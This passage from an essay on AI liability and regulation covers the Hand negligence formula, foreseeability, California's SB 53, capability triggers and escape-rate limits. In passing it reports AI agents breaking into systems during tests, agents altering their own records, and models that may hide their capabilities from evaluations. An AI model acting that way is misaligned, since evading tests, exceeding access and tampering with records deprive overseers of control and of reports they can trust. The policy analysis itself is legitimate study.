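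The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. In January 1944 a tug's crew moved some mooring lines in New York Harbor, and a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose, struck a tanker's propeller and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if

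B < P × L.

This is the threshold formula for a precaution that removes the whole risk. Hand didn't put a number on any of the three terms. He observed that the harbour was crowded, the January days were short and crews were moving barges constantly in the wartime rush, so careless work was "not beyond reasonable expectation". Keeping an attendant aboard during working hours was a small burden by comparison, and the barge's owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

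A court could reason about AI in the same way. It could ask how much it would have cost OpenAI to run its monitoring software on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and how serious an escape might have been, without hearing evidence about human extinction.

The harder question is how precisely somebody must have foreseen the harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs a home's appliances and causes a fire by turning on the stove while the owner is asleep. The owner will say that anyone could foresee injuries from an agent that controls a stove, while the developer will say that nobody could foresee the particular chain of decisions that led to the fire. Both may be right, but the owner's claim will fail if a court accepts the developer's description.

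Abungu argues that courts should judge foreseeability by the category of harm, as do two other legal scholars he discusses, Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch. He reasons that AI systems are hard to predict partly because developers choose accuracy and efficiency over designs people can understand, and that a developer shouldn't escape liability by pointing to unpredictability it chose. He would apply this broad test when a judge decides whether the developer owed the victim a duty of care. The court would still examine the details when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether its carelessness was closely enough connected to the injury. Abungu considers only personal injuries under US law, and cites other researchers who think it is unclear how courts will rule.

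California has put foreseeability into a statute about AI catastrophes. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a large enough disaster. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done at least one of these things:

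- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll and the three kinds of behaviour as if any one were enough, but the statute requires both the harm and the behaviour. The summary also notes that a New York bill, as it stood in October 2025, used the narrower phrase "probable consequence".

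SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", and it sets no minimum probability. The law can work without one partly because the catastrophes it covers are much smaller than those that p(doom) estimates cover. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought AI would more likely than not cause a disaster of about this size or larger by 2050. A company would find it hard to argue that nobody could foresee a disaster on that scale.

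Even when nobody can defend a probability, a harm can count as foreseeable if a careful developer could have named the type of harm and pointed to some evidence that it might happen, such as a test result or an earlier incident. Naming the harm is not enough, because novelists described machines that exterminate humanity long before anybody could build one. In Lohn's terms, foreseeability requires some belief in the harm as well as plausibility. By this standard, further break-ins by AI agents were clearly foreseeable after July 2026. The case for permanent loss of human control is weaker because the evidence comes from much smaller failures, though people have described the harm in detail.

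Nobody could sue after an extinction, so lawsuits can only give companies a reason to prevent smaller disasters, which might also make larger ones less likely. But a company that investigates a danger can no longer call it unforeseeable, and The ALI Adviser warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from studying and disclosing new risks.

Two proposals would make it easier for victims to win in court. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that when a model behaves in a way that would be serious wrongdoing in a human, a jury should be able to hear the case without further proof of carelessness. The Future of Life Institute (2026) goes further and proposes strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, as companies that use explosives do. This would remove the argument about whether the developer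 took enough care, but lawmakers would first have to decide that developing advanced AI is as abnormally dangerous as blasting, which also requires a judgement about how likely harm is.

### Rules that need no overall probability

A government or company can also tie precautions to what a model can do. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they test models for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards they apply if they find them. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon until it has added stronger protections. The company doesn't have to estimate when such a model will arrive or how likely doom is, because the safeguards apply only if the capability appears.

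Whoever sets the trigger still has to judge how dangerous a model with that capability would be. Expensive safeguards make sense if the model would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, but may not if the chance is one in a million. SB 53 leaves this choice to the companies. Triggers also work only if tests reveal a capability before it does harm. If tests catch 80% of dangerous models and safeguards remove 90% of the danger from those, together they remove 72% of the risk. If models learn to hide what they can do and tests catch only 40%, the figure drops to 36%. The agents that altered their own records in 2026 are a reason to take the lower figure seriously.

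Another approach is to limit how often a particular failure may happen, as regulators and engineers do for aircraft. A company could decide that an agent may reach the internet without permission in no more than one in a million runs, and check this by counting failures. If the true rate were one in a million, three million runs would have only about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so a clean record of that length is good evidence that the rate is lower. The three intrusions that Anthropic found in July 2026 amount to one per 47,000 runs, although those runs were hacking tests with a faulty setup, not ordinary use.

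Any limit on how often agents escape assumes something about how likely an escape is to cause a catastrophe. If people run agents 10 billion times a year, a limit of one escape per million runs allows 10,000 escapes. To keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 0.1%, each escape would need less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing one, and no test has measured that chance. A NASA manager could set a limit for the Space Shuttle knowing that a failure would mean losing the vehicle and its crew. An AI company doesn't know how much damage an escaped agent will do, and the amount may change with every new model.

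General resilience requires the least knowledge about AI. Hospitals that can work without their computer networks, stockpiles of protective equipment, and spare parts for power grids would help in many emergencies, whatever the cause. Such preparation can be useful even when nobody foresees the details, as Wimbledon's pandemic insurance was. Storms, pandemics and ordinary crime are common enough to justify much of the cost.

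A planner who relies on resilience is assuming that most AI disasters would resemble other disasters, leaving survivors who can repair the damage. That assumption is reasonable for a cyberattack on a power grid, but much less so for an AI system that keeps attacking while people rebuild, and stockpiles are useless if nobody survives. How to split a budget between resilience and preventing loss of control therefore depends on how likely the planner thinks each kind of disaster is.
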